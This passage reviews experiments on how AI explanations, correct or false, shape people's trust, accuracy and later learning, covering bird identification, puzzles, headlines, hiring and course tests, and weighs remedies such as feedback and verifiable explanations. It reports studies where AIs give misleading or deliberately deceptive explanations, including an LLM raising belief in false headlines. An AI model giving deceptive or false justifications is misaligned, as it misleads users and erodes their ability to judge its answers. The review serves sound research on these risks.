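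Depending on the group, the explanation was either a sentence describing the bird or the three most similar photographs in the AI's training data. The researchers chose explanations that the AI had got wrong without being prompted to mislead, which makes them more realistic than the false ones in the Spitzer study. For one bird, the AI correctly answered "Cerulean Warbler" but cited a white belly and a grey head, although this species doesn't have a grey head.

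In one format, novices' final answers were right 49.3% of the time with correct explanations and 36.7% with incorrect ones. In the other, the figures were 48.8% and 42.9%. Experts were more accurate than the AI (50%) with either kind of explanation. These percentages combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

A separate measure isolates the cases where the advice was right. When novices had started with a wrong answer in these cases, they switched to the AI's answer this often:

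| Format | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 91% | 65% | .01 |
| Sentence | 89% | 86% | .68 |

Explanations with wrong photographs made novices reject good advice, while explanations with wrong sentences made little difference. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people lost trust in the AI when the photographs showed birds that looked different from the one they were identifying. A novice has much less to object to in a short sentence about a white belly. The explanations in the Spitzer study were also text, but they were longer and cited features of the other styles participants could choose.

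Photographs that didn't match the AI's answer helped when that answer was wrong. Experts who had started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time when the photographs were inconsistent with the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time when all three showed the species the AI named. People seem to have treated a visibly bad explanation as a sign that the answer was wrong, which helps only when it is wrong.

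Cabitza and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students on a master's course in AI. A simulated version of ChatGPT supplied answers and explanations. It answered 13 puzzles correctly, but its explanations for six of these were misleading, such as the one about flowers and colours. The students were less accurate on those six than on the seven with good explanations (p < .001). A randomly chosen score on the well-explained puzzles had about a 79% chance of being higher than one on the puzzles with misleading explanations.

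The two sets of puzzles were not matched for difficulty. Cabitza and colleagues report that the six with misleading explanations were easier, so the experiment may understate the harm. But the design tied each explanation to a particular puzzle, so something else about those six could have caused the mistakes. The researchers could have ruled this out by swapping good and misleading explanations between puzzles for half of the students. The order may also have mattered, because they put nine right answers in a row at the start to build trust.

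The students' confidence did not differ significantly between the two sets (p = .086), and Cabitza and colleagues infer that the students did not realise the explanations were misleading. With only 22 students, this is weak evidence. Failing to notice a false explanation is also unlikely to have caused these errors, since the misleading explanations supported the right answer. A student who believed the explanation about colours would have discarded "flowers" and been correct. The students who went wrong had rejected the AI's answer, perhaps because its explanation seemed odd.

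### Reasons that persuade too well

An explanation that fits the AI's answer can instead make people follow the AI when they shouldn't. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated the truth of news headlines on a five-point scale before and after an AI assessed them. When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, belief in it rose by about 0.7 points, and a false explanation added another 0.3 points (p = .009). Because the AI's answer was wrong in these cases, the result doesn't show that false explanations can also undermine correct answers.

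Reasons can have this effect even when they aren't deliberately false. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. For the second half of the candidates, participants could see a rating of personality fit that they knew the AI could not see. Those who saw the AI's reasoning still agreed with the AI more often (81% to 82% of cases) than those who saw only its recommendation (77%).

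The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, but only 15.0 points for people who saw the longest version. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made people rely less on their own knowledge. However, the reasoning had slightly helped people in the first half, when they knew no more than the AI, so part of the difference may come from their higher starting accuracy.

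People in the Spitzer study and novices with mismatched photographs relied on the AI too little, whereas these participants relied on it too much. This probably depends on whether the AI's reasons appear to support its answer. If so, telling everyone to trust AI explanations less, or more, would help some users and hurt others.

### Predicting what an AI will do

Baer and colleagues tested understanding instead of reliance by asking 200 people to predict an AI's decisions. The simulated AI sorted wavy curves into two classes, according to whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A coloured highlight was supposed to mark that stretch. It covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's decision after each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

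| Correctness of explanation | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy fell significantly between 85% and 70% correctness but hardly changed between 70% and 55%, where Baer and colleagues could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. This suggests that explanations stop being useful below some threshold, rather than declining steadily in usefulness, though the experiment does not locate that threshold precisely. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85% correctness than at 100%, with a 95% interval from a 15-point loss to a 2-point gain, so a small drop in correctness may or may not reduce accuracy.

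The averages also combine people who worked out the AI's rule with people who didn't. With fully correct explanations, 23 of 51 participants got at least 80% of their predictions right. With explanations that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75%. The experiment had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether poor highlights misled people or just didn't help them.

These scores measure how well participants understood the AI, not their skill at a task. Participants had to predict the AI's decisions, and the highlights stayed on the screen throughout the test. In the Spitzer post-test, by contrast, people had to recognise buildings without advice or explanations.

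One result is relevant to the Spitzer study's comparison with Clever Hans. Of the 23 people who saw fully correct explanations and predicted well, only 12 could describe the pattern the AI was detecting. Nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. Evidently, people can do a task well and give a false account of how it works even when nobody has misled them. To blame wrong explanations for this, researchers would have to show that it happens more often with wrong explanations than without them.

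### After the AI is gone

Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute's *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023) provides the clearest evidence that people can keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. In three experiments, people classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis task, some of them with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Those people repeated its errors when they later worked without it. But unlike in the Spitzer study, the AI's advice itself was wrong, so they could have learned the errors directly from its answers.

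Real chatbots often get both the answer and the reasons wrong. Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026) ran a small study, *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, with students in two master's courses at a German university. Some students saw GPT-4o's answers and explanations, some of them wrong, while taking a multiple-choice test. After a break of about an hour, they retook the test without GPT-4o's help.

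| Course and group | Students | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data visualisation, GPT-4o first | 10 | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| Data visualisation, no GPT-4o | 15 | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| Computer vision, GPT-4o first | 9 | 86.1% | 89.9% |
| Computer vision, no GPT-4o | 16 | 91.4% | 91.8% |

A third group in each course saw GPT-4o's output only on the second attempt. The researchers found no significant effects with their preferred statistical tests, which suit small samples better. In computer vision, students who saw the output did worse on the first attempt than those who didn't. GPT-4o scored only 84.4% on that course's test, so copying it would have lowered most students' marks. But with so few students, chance could easily explain the gap. The study also can't separate the effect of wrong explanations from that of wrong answers, because no group saw answers alone and GPT-4o's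 mistakes determined which questions had wrong output.

People's unaided performance can also suffer when the AI makes no mistakes. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people put objects in order using logical clues. In the middle stage, some could pay a small part of their bonus for a hint, which was always right and came with no explanation. People who bought hints later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute without help, compared with 3.86 for people who bought none. But because people chose whether to buy hints, those who did may already have been finding the puzzles harder.

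The randomly assigned groups are a fairer comparison. Their accuracy afterwards was practically the same (p = .91), but people who had been offered cheap hints took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who never had access to hints. Lack of practice alone may explain this. Researchers therefore can't attribute a later decline in performance to wrong explanations without an answer-only group like the one in the Spitzer study.

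### Signals, reflection and checks

Spitzer and colleagues propose showing users how uncertain the AI is, prompting them to reflect, and checking explanations before users see them. They tested none of these measures, and evidence from other studies is patchy.

Morrison and colleagues tested something close to an uncertainty signal by using explanations with confident words such as "definitely", cautious ones such as "might be", or neither. The wording did not significantly change how people relied on the AI. However, the wording was unrelated to whether the AI was right, so participants had no good reason to heed it. A signal that tracks the AI's reliability might work better, and 31 of the 136 participants said they wanted the wording to match the AI's confidence.

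Such a signal would also have to distinguish the answer from the explanation, since only the explanations were unreliable in the Spitzer study. Cabitza and colleagues recommend that systems withhold explanations for low-confidence answers. This would block some persuasive arguments for wrong answers, but not false explanations for correct, high-confidence answers.

Prompting people to reflect might help, because education research has found that students often learn better when they explain their reasoning. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested the idea on 39 people learning how two simulated robots choose their routes. Some explained their predictions in writing, and others also explained and corrected a route that the instructions said was wrong. Neither group did significantly better than a control group, either immediately or about a day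 later. The abstract reports better retention, but it bases this on trends that were not significant. The study started with 12 to 14 people per group, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. It also can't show how misleading explanations affect people, because participants knew which routes were wrong.

Making people think before they see the AI's answer is another form of reflection. All of Chen and colleagues' participants had to choose a candidate first, and the AI's reasoning still swayed them. No group skipped this step, so we can't tell whether it reduced the effect. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people who worked longer on their own before asking for hints improved more, but they again chose this themselves, so the extra time may not have caused the improvement.

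Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to spot bad arguments, because participants found logically invalid explanations less convincing. This would help when an explanation's reasons don't support its conclusion, but not when a novice reads a logically valid argument based on a false statement about Art Nouveau.

Checking explanations in advance would spare users from having to spot such errors themselves. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models can often reject their own faulty proof steps, which suggests that a second pass could catch some errors. But a proof can be checked against strict rules, unlike an explanation of an architectural style. None of these experiments tested whether people learn more from explanations that have passed an automatic check.

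### Feedback and verification

Telling people the right answer after each case could help them learn when to trust an AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. They measured "synergy" in standard deviations, as the performance of a person and an AI together minus that of whichever did better alone. A negative value means the two did worse together than the better one did alone.

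In studies with explanations but no feedback, synergy averaged −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). In studies with both, it averaged +0.3, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues think feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is and so make better use of its explanations.

This is a correlation between studies. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and only ten provided any. Those ten may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having easier tasks or more capable participants. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis while accounting for other study characteristics one at a time, and the association kept the same direction. However, combinations of differences, or differences that nobody recorded, could still explain it. They call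 for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Even if feedback improves joint performance, it might not prevent the misinformation effect. Suppose the AI labels a building Art Nouveau, gives a false reason, and the user then learns that the label was right. The user now has good reason to trust the next label, and trusting the AI's labels would have prevented many of the mistakes in the Spitzer study's main task. But the user still hasn't learned that the reason was false, and the AI's success may make it more believable. Feedback would have to cover the explanation too, for example by showing which of the cited features really belong to the style.

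In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and co-author Daniel Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. For example, finding out whether a maze has a way through can take a long time, but if the AI highlights a path, anyone can quickly follow it and see whether it hits a wall. A list of the factors that influenced a prediction about reoffending doesn't let people check whether the prediction is right, even if it faithfully describes the AI's reasoning.

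Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the studies' results were known.

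For a novice identifying a building's style, a verifiable explanation might show the photograph beside labelled examples of each style and point out the shared feature. The novice could then check that the building has the feature and that the feature belongs to the style. Participants in Spitzer and colleagues' study could make a similar check by reopening the written descriptions, but they had to decide to do so themselves.

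Checking an explanation can show that it is wrong without showing whether the answer is wrong, which matters especially when a correct answer comes with a false explanation. If the AI's highlighted path runs through a wall, the maze may still have a way through. Users who find a false reason need to reject it without automatically rejecting the answer. Fok and Weld were also concerned with making good decisions, not with learning, and someone who checks a hundred highlighted paths may become no better at solving mazes.
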